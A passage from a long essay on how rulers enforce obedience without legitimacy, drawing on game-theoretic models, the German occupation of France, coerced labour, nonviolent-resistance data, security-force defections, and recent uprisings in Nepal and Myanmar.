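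A government in this position therefore needs 4.2 times its capacity only if it wants to be safe from an outbreak of any size, or if order has already collapsed and it has to push violations back over the peak. Once violations are past the peak, it could send the extra enforcers elsewhere, like Kleiman's attendants, and hold the population down with 60 until the next shock. A ruler with one mobile force could recover a country district by district this way, provided the districts didn't all rise at once.

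### What the model leaves out

A ruler could make up for a shortage of enforcers by raising the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the threshold from *N*/4 to *N*/8, and at a penalty of about 42, a capacity of 60 is enough for all 1,000 unwilling people. Kleiman doubts that severity works this well in practice. Many offenders are impulsive or badly informed, and he argues that swift and certain punishment deters them more than severe punishment. Severe penalties may also use up enforcement capacity, because imprisoning someone can require guards for years, while collecting a fine requires only a clerk.

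Enforcers also need not choose violators at random, and dropping this assumption changes the result more than anything else. In the blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), Kleiman imagines two people, Al and Bob, who can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty. The state can punish only one of them. If both violate and the state picks one at random, each expects to lose only $7.50, so both violate. If the state instead announces that it will punish Al first, Al complies because he would otherwise be certain to be punished. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too.

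The same method works on a thousand people if the state publishes the order in which it will punish violators and everyone knows their place in it. Nobody wants to be the highest violator on the list, so nobody violates, and the capacity to punish one person works as well as the capacity to punish 250. This requires enforcers who can tell who is violating, and subjects who are confident that everyone above them will obey to avoid punishment. If the state can punish 60 people and the first 60 on the list would rather be punished than obey, they use up its capacity and everyone below them can violate safely. Rulers often put the leaders of a movement at the top, which makes sense as deterrence, but leaders are also the people most likely to accept punishment for the cause.

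Organisation matters even when enforcers choose their targets at random. In the model, 65 people who trust one another can bring down an order that a thousand people privately reject. Without that trust, fear of acting alone may keep all of them at home. An organisation can also pay its members' fines and feed their families while they are in prison, which has the same effect as lowering the penalty.

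The model also holds capacity fixed, although much of it depends on the public. If hostile witnesses stopped talking to the police and capacity fell from 60 to 30, the tipping point would drop from 64 violators to 31. Enforcers who refuse orders also reduce capacity, while machines that detect or punish violations increase it.

### Soldiers per thousand inhabitants

The model cannot supply a ratio of enforcers to population because its unit is punishments, not people. Military planners have looked for such a ratio in past occupations and counterinsurgencies. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued that the number of soldiers needed depends on population size and has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary people. He counted the soldiers and police in a range of cases.

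| Case | Security forces per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, police-type occupation after October 1945 | 2.2 |
| Cambodia, United Nations mission | 2.2 |
| Punjab, campaign against Sikh militants | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, American intervention of 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, British campaign in 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | about 20 |

The highest figure, 20 troops and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, has become a rule of thumb for stabilising a hostile country. England and Wales have about 2.4 police officers per 1,000 residents. Under the rule, they would need about 1.2 million troops and police, more than eight times as many. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that the forces did not always win.

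The American constabulary in Germany and the UN force in Cambodia had the same ratio of personnel to population, one for every 450 people, but very different results. Quinlivan judged the constabulary entirely adequate for keeping public order and controlling the black market. The UN force had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing anyone. The Germans had just lost a total war, and few can have thought that the Americans had a right to rule them, so a population can evidently be easy to police without accepting its rulers as legitimate.

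In Punjab, human rights organisations accused the security forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. India still needed 115,000 men there, at more than twice the German ratio. This is only one case, but it counts against the idea that a harsh enough penalty makes up for a small force.

Later studies tested the ratios on larger sets of cases. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a US Army analysis of 42 insurgencies that put the minimum at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, with more required as violence increases. For a country of ten million people, that is 28,000 soldiers instead of the 200,000 that the rule of thumb would require. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, studied 41 cases from a database that the Army's analysts had compiled and found that troop density does matter.

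More troops therefore seem to help, but 20 per 1,000 is not a threshold that separates failure from success. Researchers probably can't estimate a precise figure, because governments send the most troops to the most dangerous places, just as cities with more crime hire more police, and this makes large forces look less effective than they are. Defeating guerrillas is also a different task from getting people to pay taxes or obey a curfew, and an army might manage one without the other.

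In Malaya and Northern Ireland, the cases with the highest ratios, the government could field 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants because a good part of the population supported it. Malaya had 111,000 full-time security personnel in 1952, of whom about 71,000 were police and special constables, most of them recruited locally. Another 210,000 people belonged to a part-time Home Guard, though not all were armed or active. In Northern Ireland the police came mostly from the Protestant majority, which largely supported British rule.

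Foreign troops can fill the gap only in small countries. Quinlivan calculated that keeping just ten soldiers per 1,000 people in a country or city of one million could require about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. Units have to rotate home to rest and retrain, so within two years every infantry soldier would have served a tour, and many would have started a second. A government that polices its own people avoids this rotation, but it has to recruit its soldiers from the population it is trying to control.

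## Obedience without legitimacy

A ruler can rely on soldiers who hate him as long as each soldier expects the others to follow orders. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined the extreme case in *Rule by fear* (1983) and again in a later book on Hobbes. In it, everyone obeys a tyrant whom everyone hates, including the police and the army.

In such a country, a shopkeeper pays the tyrant's tax because she expects a constable to arrest her if she doesn't. The constable would arrest her because he expects his sergeant to punish him if he refuses, and the sergeant expects the same from his captain. The tyrant may be too old and ill to hurt anyone himself, but each of his bodyguards obeys because he expects the others to shoot him if he doesn't.

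Suppose a ruler has ten bodyguards, and a mutiny succeeds if at least six of them take part. All ten would welcome a successful mutiny, but a guard who rebels with fewer than five others will die. Each guard therefore stays at his post if he expects the rest to stay. If all ten expect this, they are all correct, and fear makes them behave as loyal guards would.

Hume denied that fear could be the foundation of a government. Kavka answers that the tyrant's agents can fear one another. An essay in Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, goes further and claims that public opinion itself rests on fear. But the agents' fear depends on what they expect the other agents to do, and they would have nothing to fear if those expectations changed.

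Every real tyrant has probably had some supporters. A few loyal guards would make him safer, because a mutiny would need more of the other guards to join.

### Basu's unwanted king

The economist Kaushik Basu (1986) showed in *One Kind of Power* that an unwanted ruler could survive without punishing anyone. In his model, a person is disloyal if he refuses to cooperate with the ruler or has dealings with anyone disloyal. Suppose that a man gains 5 by refusing, but loses 1 from the ruler's punishment and 10 from being shunned. If he expects everyone else to stay loyal, refusing leaves him 6 worse off, or 5 worse off without the punishment. His neighbours shun him because others would shun them if they didn't. The model also works without a ruler, since "loyalty" could mean taking part in a ritual that everyone dislikes.

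Basu worked this out for an economy in which each person owns one good and needs some of everybody else's. Suppose there are three people with six units each, and each person's welfare is the product of the amounts of the three goods they consume. If they trade freely, each consumes two units of every good and has a welfare of 8. A king who takes one unit from each person reduces this to about 4.6. Someone who refuses to pay keeps all six units of their own good but has nobody to trade with, so their welfare is zero.

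The threat to shun him has to be believable. A neighbour's welfare would be zero if she shunned him, because she couldn't get his good, and also zero if she kept trading with him, because she expects the third person to shun her. In the model, only the king's displeasure, however slight, makes her prefer to shun him. Outside the model, a customer usually loses very little by avoiding one disgraced shopkeeper, so the threat is easier to believe.

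Basu's political example comes from a 1978 essay by the Czech writer Václav Havel. A greengrocer puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the workers of the world, but refusing would get him into trouble. Basu thinks Havel's real insight is that most of the superiors who would harass the greengrocer don't believe in the slogan either and are under the same pressure. Basu set out to show that Havel's description was logically possible and left open whether it was accurate.

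In this kind of society, behaviour is a poor guide to people's attitudes. Basu added an outer province whose inhabitants want only goods they produce among themselves, so they lose nothing if the rest of the kingdom refuses to trade with them. They appear brave because they don't pay the king, while the people of the inner province appear to be his cronies because they do. Yet the people of the inner province may care less about his favour than those in the outer one do.

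Everyone in the inner province would be better off if they all stopped paying together. But somebody has to suggest it first, and Basu supposes that making the suggestion also counts as disloyalty. The king has to be careful too, because if he demanded two units instead of one, people might begin to doubt that their neighbours would keep paying, and he could end up with nothing.

Ordinary law can work similarly. According to *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021), drivers respect the speed limit because they fear punishment, and the traffic police punish speeding drivers because the police fear punishment too. A democracy can therefore depend on the same circle of expectations as Kavka's tyranny, even if most of its citizens think the speed limit is reasonable.

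### Why revolutions surprise people

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real political wishes. He argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps it looking weak. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can then bring down a government that had seemed unshakeable.

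Suppose that ten people all want a new government. One of them protests whatever the others do. Two will join once two people are protesting. Six more will join one at a time, as the number of protesters reaches three, four, five, six, seven and eight. The last never protests. At first only one person protests, and nobody joins him. If one of the two who were waiting for a second protester becomes slightly braver and joins him, the other follows, and soon nine people are protesting, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

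The East German revolution of 1989 fits this pattern. Early in 1990, the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent simply said yes, and about three-quarters said it had completely surprised them.

Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so burdens them to varying degrees. If so, many will stop as soon as it seems safe. A regime can therefore lose its apparent supporters much faster than it could lose sincere ones.

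Kuran's theory is difficult to test before a revolution, because people in a quiet country could be frightened or reasonably content. Testimony afterward is not much better evidence, since people who supported the old government have good reason to say they always hated it.

Repression also makes it harder for the ruler to judge the danger. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, modelled a ruler whose repression leaves both him and his opponents unsure how popular he is. He can mobilise his forces against a threat that may not exist, or save the expense and risk being caught unprepared. A ruler in this position cannot work out how many enforcers he needs, because he doesn't know how many subjects are unwilling to obey.

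Whether people revolt depends on what they can learn about one another as well as on how unhappy they are. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism survives its crises, shows this with a standard model of revolt. Suppose that joining a revolt costs each person half of what victory would be worth to them. If everyone knows exactly how many people a revolt needs, everyone may join or nobody may, depending on what each expects of the others. If people instead have slightly different private impressions of that number, the model has a single outcome. Revolt happens if it needs less than half the population and does not happen if it needs more.

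*Crisis without Collapse* argues that personalised media keep people quiet by giving them no public signal of how widespread discontent is. But the model also implies that a weak enough regime is certain to fall when people rely on private impressions. Taking away public signals protects governments that only a large majority could overthrow, but not those that a smaller group could.

### The lack of an alternative

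Przeworski argued that regimes survive without legitimacy when people see no preferable alternative. He later made this claim more precise in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), writing that the danger to an authoritarian regime comes from organised projects for a different future, rather than from the loss of legitimacy itself. Fear and the lack of an alternative can both keep a country quiet, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the police disappeared. A frightened supporter of a banned party might march the next day, while someone who thinks that every possible government would be equally bad would stay at home.

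Przeworski's *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy*, written around 1980, looks at the same problem inside the ruling group. A general who breaks with the regime does well if enough of his colleagues join him and very badly if they don't. Staying loyal is also dangerous, because he may end up on the losing side. His interests may therefore poorly predict what he will do when his expectations of the others are changing quickly.

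In this account, events matter partly because members of the ruling group infer from them that others may be about to move. Przeworski's examples include the approaching death of a regime's founder, an economic crisis and foreign pressure. A loss of legitimacy can have the same effect if it appears as mass unrest or widespread disobedience, but not if disbelief stays private. He thought the first critical step came when some faction of the ruling group sought support outside it. He also thought that highly cohesive dictatorships usually fell only in war, a claim that the revolutions of 1989 made harder to defend.

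Przeworski had seen in Poland how cautious a regime could be. In 1965 the authorities let voters in rural council elections reject the official candidates at meetings and nominate others. Party membership was almost the same among the replacements as among those rejected, and Przeworski, who helped to write the official analysis, found no movement against the ruling party. The leadership still couldn't tolerate the experiment, which he attributed to a dislike of any uncertainty about results. The party may also not have wanted villagers to discover together that they could vote an official out.

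His later *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) criticises models of dictatorship for ignoring how rulers provide things that people value. He argues that autocracies may have real popular support, though support for any regime is hard to measure. Kavka's and Basu's models assume that everyone wants the ruler gone, so they show only that everyone could obey a ruler whom everyone hates, and cannot be evidence that real subjects feel that way.

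This means we can't infer from a small number of enforcers that subjects obey willingly. But the ruler in these models still depends on what his subjects expect of one another. In the earlier model of a thousand unwilling subjects, an outbreak of 65 was enough to end order. This is a reason to ask, as Marquez does, which mechanism produces obedience, because a regime that depends on expectations can fall in an afternoon, while belief in a regime's right to rule may take years to fade.

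### Germany in France

Foreign occupation is a good case for studying obedience without legitimacy, because few people think an invader has a right to rule them. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined cases including Nazi rule in western Europe, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless conquerors can extract wealth from modern industrial countries. Such countries produce a large surplus, and their railways, records and central administrations help an occupier control them. Nationalism makes people resent the occupier, but each potential resister still faces the danger of acting alone.

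France was the richest country Germany conquered. The armistice of June 1940 required it to pay for the German army occupying it, and Germany set the payment at 20 million marks a day, far more than the army cost. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimated that the payments took more than a third of French GDP in 1941 and 1942, and more than half in 1943. In *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), they calculated that bearing this cost required the French to consume 16 per cent less for twenty years.

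Germany used very few police to do this. Historians usually put the German police in the occupied zone in mid-1942 at fewer than 3,000, or roughly one for every 9,000 inhabitants. The French police numbered about 100,000 in a country of about 40 million people, which is close to the ratio in England and Wales today. These figures exclude the German army, which had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in France for much of the war. Most were there to fight the Allies, but everybody knew they could put down a revolt.

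French officials did most of the work of raising money for the occupation. The Treasury used taxes, loans and advances from the Bank of France. Rationing and price controls left people with little to buy, so many lent their spare francs to the government. Savers could therefore help finance the occupation without ever meeting a German. Germany then spent its francs in France, where many firms welcomed the orders.

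These officials had reasons to stay in their posts, since they needed their salaries and Germany held about a million and a half French prisoners of war. Many also considered Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy lawful because parliament had voted by 569 to 80 in July 1940 to give him full powers. Occupied France is an imperfect example of rule without legitimacy because the Germans had almost none of their own but governed through a French state that had some.

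Germany depended on this help more for some aims than for others. French police carried out most of the mass arrests of Jews in the summer of 1942, including about 13,000 in the Paris region in two days that July. Germany deported about 42,000 Jews from France that year but only about 17,000 in 1943, although its army by then occupied the whole country. French officials had become less cooperative, but this explains only part of the fall, because many of the remaining Jews had also gone into hiding, often with the help of neighbours.

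The labour draft followed a similar course. From February 1943, Vichy conscripted young men to work in Germany, and the early quotas were largely filled. Those who evaded the draft risked losing their ration cards. This threat resembles one in another of Basu's models, where a labourer accepts a landlord's terrible offer because the landlord can get the local merchant to stop selling to him. But more and more men hid on farms or in the hills, and some gendarmes warned them before coming to look. In early 1944 Germany demanded about a million more workers and got only tens of thousands. By then most people in France expected Germany to lose. Germany had also exempted many men in French factories that worked for it, which left fewer to draft.

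The occupation payments, by contrast, reached their highest share of GDP in 1943, when Vichy was losing its remaining support. The Treasury and the central bank could make the payments with fairly few officials, whereas arrests and conscription depended on thousands of policemen visiting particular addresses and on neighbours telling them who lived there. The loss of goodwill therefore hurt the Germans most in tasks that needed the most people's help.

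Occupied Poland suggests that an invader can do without a collaborating government if it is brutal enough. Germany set up no Polish equivalent of Vichy in the General Government, the part of Poland it ruled as a separate territory. It still took more than a million workers, many of them in street round-ups, from a population less than half that of France. Even there it used Polish police and village heads, and threatened to punish them if they missed their quotas.

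### What threats can produce

After a round-up delivers a man to a factory, his guards still have to get useful work out of him. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economist Stefano Fenoaltea explained why threats of pain suit work that mainly requires effort but spoil work that mainly requires care. Threats make people work harder, but they also make them anxious and resentful, and workers in that state are careless or deliberately destructive.

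Suppose a worker produces 100 units a month and makes 5 mistakes, and the whip raises this to 130 units and 10 mistakes. If each mistake does one unit of damage, the master ends up with 120 units instead of 95, so he will use the whip. If each mistake does ten units of damage, he ends up with 30 instead of 50, so he would do better not to use it. In this example, the whip leaves him with more only if a mistake does less than six units of damage.

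Gang labour on the cotton plantations of the American South was well suited to coercion, because an overseer could see who was falling behind and a clumsy stroke of the hoe did little damage. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that after emancipation the hours worked per head by the rural black population fell by roughly a third, as women and children left the fields and men worked shorter days. Slaveholders had used force to extract a great deal of labour that people would not give when they had a choice.

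Skilled slaves in Roman cities, such as goldsmiths, clerks and shop managers, did work that needed care and handled valuable things out of their masters' sight. Many masters let them keep some of their earnings and eventually buy their freedom. Masters had every legal right to use the whip, and they would hardly have given up so much if whipping had worked as well. Vineyards were an exception. Columella, a Roman writer on farming, reported that chained slaves tended most of them, even though bad pruning can harm a vine for years.

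Stalin's prison laboratories are the best-known case suggesting that rulers can obtain skilled work through terror. The secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and later put him in charge of a prisoner-staffed design bureau that produced the Tu-2 bomber. The prisoners there included Sergei Korolev, who had nearly died in the Kolyma camps and later led the Soviet space programme.

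These prisoners worked under the threat of being sent back to the camps. They also ate far better than ordinary prisoners and could hope for early release, which Tupolev won in 1941. Some loved the work, and after the German invasion many wanted the Soviet Union to win. The laboratories show that a state can get excellent work from people it has treated monstrously, but they don't refute Fenoaltea's claim about threats alone, because reward and patriotism also motivated the prisoners. It helped that the authorities could detect a bad bomber design in flight tests, whereas bad pruning in a vineyard may go unnoticed until the next harvest.

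## What happens when cooperation is withdrawn

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from the society they govern. His theory rests on the difference between one person refusing to cooperate and a whole society refusing. If Andrei Tupolev had refused to design bombers, Stalin could have sent him to a camp and given the work to another prisoner, but he could not have sent every engineer, clerk and railway worker to the camps if they had all refused, because no one would have run the trains. Sharp listed six sources of power: the ruler's authority, the number of people who help him, their skills, the habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish.

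Sharp argued, much as Hume had, that a ruler needs helpers even to punish people who refuse to help him, and that something other than punishment must hold those helpers together. Kavka's tyrant shows that punishment alone could, in principle, hold them together. Punishment also fails if people would rather suffer it than obey. The more closely a ruler wants to control his subjects' lives, the more of their assistance he needs.

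Sharp called this cooperation consent, even when people did not think the ruler had a right to rule. According to *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin, 1989), he thought people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest and lack of confidence as well as moral obligation. People who have only ever obeyed out of fear can therefore bring down a government by refusing to obey. Losing faith in a government does it little harm if people keep working and paying taxes.

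Refusal also has to be collective. Sharp thought that rulers can deal with isolated subjects one at a time, so he stressed the importance of churches, unions, villages and other bodies that can act independently of the state.

Martin sympathised with the theory but thought its division of society into rulers and subjects left out too much. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Many people also gain something from a system that oppresses them, much as La Boétie's clerks and tax farmers did. When workers walk out of a factory, the company can usually hire others.

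### Whether the ruler needs them

Sharp himself wrote that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to the number of people and institutions that disobey, and to "the degree of the rulers' dependence upon them". His theory therefore holds only where rulers need the groups that disobey, because they lose nothing when a group they do not need stops cooperating.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year and spends 40 on its soldiers and police. If 70 comes from taxes and 30 from gas exports, a complete tax strike leaves it unable to pay them in full. If 30 comes from taxes and 70 from gas, it can lose all its tax revenue and still have 30 left after paying them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* makes a similar point about states that depend on oil or minerals, whose exports need few workers but can pay for a great deal of coercion.

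In *Nonviolence and the case of the extremely ruthless opponent*, Summy (1994) proposed judging whether nonviolent resistance can work by how much the opponent depends on the resisters, rather than by how ruthless the opponent is. Critics often argue that it can work only against fairly gentle opponents, but a brutal ruler may have to bargain with miners if he needs their coal, while a milder one can ignore people from whom he wants nothing.

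The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung thought that social distance mattered because people find it easier to harm those they regard as alien. He suggested that an oppressed group with no leverage over its rulers should work through intermediaries, each close enough to the next to influence it. He called this the great chain of nonviolence.

Galtung applied these ideas to the Palestinians in a 1989 book. Israel's response to the Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987 shows how a state can reduce its dependence on cooperation. In 1987 more than 100,000 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza worked in Israel, making up over a third of the territories' workforce but only about 7 per cent of Israel's. During the uprising, Palestinians held strikes, boycotted Israeli goods and withheld taxes. In 1989 the Israeli army sealed off Beit Sahour, a town near Bethlehem that was refusing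 to pay, for about six weeks and seized furniture and machinery in place of the taxes.

In the 1990s Israel kept out many Palestinian workers, mainly because of attacks on Israelis rather than strikes, and let employers bring in people from Romania, Thailand and elsewhere. By 1996 it was issuing about 100,000 permits a year for foreign workers. Builders and farmers complained about losing the Palestinians, but workers whom a state can replace within a few years have little bargaining power. Lost wages also hurt the Palestinians far more than lost labour hurt Israel.

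The East Timorese had even less cooperation to withhold. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) reports that its campaign against armed resistance had killed nearly a third of the population by 1980. After Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession in 1991, activists tried to win over Indonesians, whose cooperation President Suharto did depend on. They learned Indonesian, studied at Indonesian universities and protested in Indonesian streets. Suharto fell in 1998, and almost 80 per cent of East Timorese voters chose independence the following year. This looks like an example of Galtung's chain, though strong foreign pressure and the strain on Indonesia's economy also contributed.

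### How often mass campaigns succeed

Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it had a discernible effect on the outcome and achieved its stated aim within two years of ending. By this measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. They acknowledged that the true rate for nonviolent campaigns may be lower, because movements that the police suppress early are seldom recorded.

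Among nonviolent campaigns, defections by security forces multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46. The researchers counted only large-scale breakdowns in the execution of orders as defections, not routine individual desertions. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a 50 per cent chance of success without defections would have about a 98 per cent chance with them. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 94 campaigns. The published results also list several negative values for the same kind of ratio, which can never be negative.

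A more serious problem is that the data do not show whether regimes fell because soldiers defected or soldiers defected because they saw that the regime was falling. Defections also occurred in only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In many of the revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials may have changed sides even though the security forces did not.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. They found that it misreported some results and that others did not hold after modest changes in method. They conclude that the data do not clearly show that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. People may choose peaceful methods more often where they already have a good chance of winning. If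 so, the raw success rates reflect differences between the governments that the campaigns faced more than the effects of the methods.

The newer figures in Chenoweth (2020), *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, cover 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. They use a stricter time limit, which requires a campaign to succeed within a year of its peak.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
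|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when 65 per cent succeeded. But according to the web page of Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed. The two figures probably measure different things, since it is easier to remove a president than to establish a democracy.

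In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the campaigns themselves. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Over half of the later campaigns had a violent fringe, up from about a third. They also relied more on demonstrations, which are easy to organise online, and less on strikes. In Sharp's terms, demonstrators who keep going to work withdraw very little of the cooperation that a ruler needs.

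But armed rebellions have also become much less successful, and the habits of peaceful protesters can't explain that. The loss of superpower sponsors after the Cold War may explain part of the decline. Governments have probably also become better at defeating opponents of every kind.

In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth now gives more weight to a decline in defections, especially among security forces, than to the reliance on street protest. Rulers have learned to purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, train the rest to resist protesters' appeals, and bring in outsiders for the worst tasks.

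Some movements may fail because fewer people want to withdraw their cooperation than the activists think. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization*, a summary of a 2025 meeting of activists and researchers, acknowledges that some autocrats are quite popular. It notes that these autocrats hold elections, even if they rig them, and present their attacks on democratic institutions as reforms.

Greater brutality is a less convincing explanation. According to the Peace Science Digest, governments carried out mass killings in 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68 per cent of violent ones. But smaller-scale killing has become more common. After 2007, 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns faced some form of lethal violence, up from 80 per cent before.

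### When soldiers and police refuse

In October 2000, Serbian police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on demonstrators who wanted President Slobodan Milošević out of office. Some later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. In Chenoweth's view, quoted in Harvard Magazine, the police decided their long-term interests lay with the people in front of them rather than "the guy behind them".

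A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Suppose that a soldier will be better off by *a* for having obeyed if the regime survives, because he keeps his salary and avoids prison. If it falls, he will be better off by *b* for having refused, because the new government won't put him on trial and may keep him on. Shooting people also costs him *c*, in guilt or in trouble with his family, whoever wins. If he thinks the regime's chance of survival is *q*, he obeys when *qa* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b* + *c*, or

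*q* > (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*).

The values below are invented.

| Soldier | *a* | *b* | *c* | He obeys if he puts the regime's chances above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruit told to guard a road | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| The same recruit told to fire on a crowd | 10 | 10 | 3 | 65% |
| The same recruit with much better pay | 20 | 10 | 3 | 43% |
| Ruler's kinsman with no future under anyone else | 10 | 1 | 3 | 36% |
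| Foreign fighter who can go home | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10% |

The recruit's estimate of *q* depends largely on what he expects other soldiers to do. If he puts the regime's chances at 70 per cent, he will fire. If he then hears that a neighbouring battalion has gone back to barracks and lowers his estimate to 60 per cent, he will refuse, and his refusal will lower someone else's. The foreign fighter would keep shooting through all of this. (A machine would have no such threshold at all.)

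Chin, Song and Wright (2022) argue in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* that a dictator's personal control of his security forces matters separately from their size. In 1958 Iraq's monarchy ordered troops to march to the aid of the king of Jordan. They instead marched on Baghdad and killed the royal family, which a larger army would not have prevented.

Saddam Hussein avoided this. After the Gulf War and the uprisings that followed, he created the Special Republican Guard under his younger son and filled it with fellow Sunnis, members of loyal tribes and relatives from his home region of Tikrit. Guardsmen had better equipment and training than the regular army, and they could expect little from a government of the Shia and Kurds they were fighting. Saddam stayed in power until an American invasion removed him.

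Such arrangements also make a coup less likely, just as a few guards known to be loyal would discourage the rest of the ten bodyguards from mutiny.

Bahrain's monarchy relies on foreigners and on recruitment by sect. The royal family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia, but the security forces are largely Sunni and include many men from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries. When mass protests threatened the monarchy in 2011, Saudi Arabia sent troops. The monarchy survived even though more than 3.5 per cent of the population had joined the protests, a level of participation that Chenoweth had found almost always brought success.

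If a country is large enough, its government can use troops from other regions who have no ties to the protesters. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership arrested him and brought in units from across China, which took the square on the night of 3 June. Other generals obeyed, so his refusal did not stop the killing.

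Relying on loyal forces has drawbacks. Officers chosen for loyalty may be bad at fighting wars and gathering intelligence, which can lead them to punish people indiscriminately. Chin and colleagues think this matters less against unarmed crowds, where willingness to shoot counts for more than skill. Rulers must also find the money for better pay, and the regular army may resent seeing it go to a rival force.

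Soldiers and police can withhold cooperation without open mutiny. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while soldiers were more likely to desert or change sides during violent ones. This may explain why Stephan and Chenoweth, who used a single measure of defection, found that nonviolent methods had no significant effect on it. A policeman who is told to clear a square can pretend that his van won't start, which reduces the state's enforcement capacity even though he hasn't joined the opposition.

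Uprisings are rarer where the security forces are loyal. Nearly 60 per cent of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign, according to Chin and colleagues. Turkmenistan's first president gave his clansmen key security posts, and in 1995 his forces broke up a protest of a few hundred people before it could grow. Regimes like this rarely appear in the campaign data, so the success rates probably overstate how often mass refusal would succeed against them.

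### Nepal

On 8 September 2025, young people in Kathmandu marched against corruption and a ban on social media, and police shot 19 people dead. The next day crowds burned down the parliament building and the homes of leading politicians, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Dozens of people died over the two days. Within the week Nepal had an interim government under a leader whom young activists had chosen in discussions on the messaging platform Discord, as Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) recount in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*.

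Oli fell because the police could not control the crowds and the army did not fight to keep him in office. He fell within two days, which is too short a time for a tax strike or a labour shortage to hurt a government. The army moved into the streets on the night he resigned, restored order, and helped negotiate the handover. Its officers could expect to keep their ranks under whoever came next, so they had little to gain by killing people for Oli.

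Nobody seriously disputed that Oli held office lawfully, but this did not help him much. A professional army that respects the constitution may feel bound to protect the state rather than the person running it. Most of the anger was about corruption, so it concerned whether his government could be trusted, which Levi's theory treats separately from whether he had the right to hold office.

The outcomes of other recent uprisings also depended on the armed forces. In Bangladesh in 2024, security forces killed hundreds of protesters, but the army then declined to fire on crowds to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit joined the protesters and its colonel made himself president. In Tanzania later that month, a crackdown after an election killed more than a thousand people, according to Chenoweth and Cebul, and the government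 stayed in power.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, three months after Aung San Suu Kyi's party won more than 80 per cent of the elected seats in parliament, so the junta began with little legitimacy. Doctors walked out of state hospitals within days, and teachers, railway workers, bank staff and officials followed. By May the junta had suspended about 125,000 schoolteachers for joining the strike. Many households stopped paying their electricity bills, and many people refused to pay tax or buy state lottery tickets.

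This was close to what Sharp had recommended. Tax revenue fell sharply, banks ran short of cash, and much of the public health system stopped working. But the generals could do without schools and hospitals for much longer than the public could. They sent soldiers with the bill collectors and cut off electricity to people who didn't pay.

The junta also had money that did not depend on public goodwill. Offshore gas fields, which need few workers, earned it more than a billion dollars a year from sales to Thailand and China. It made exporters exchange some of their foreign earnings at an artificially low official rate, and it borrowed from the central bank, which amounts to printing money. The kyat fell from about 1,300 to the dollar before the coup to more than 4,000 on the black market by 2024. Such inflation leaves everyone poorer, but it works like a tax that nobody can refuse to pay.

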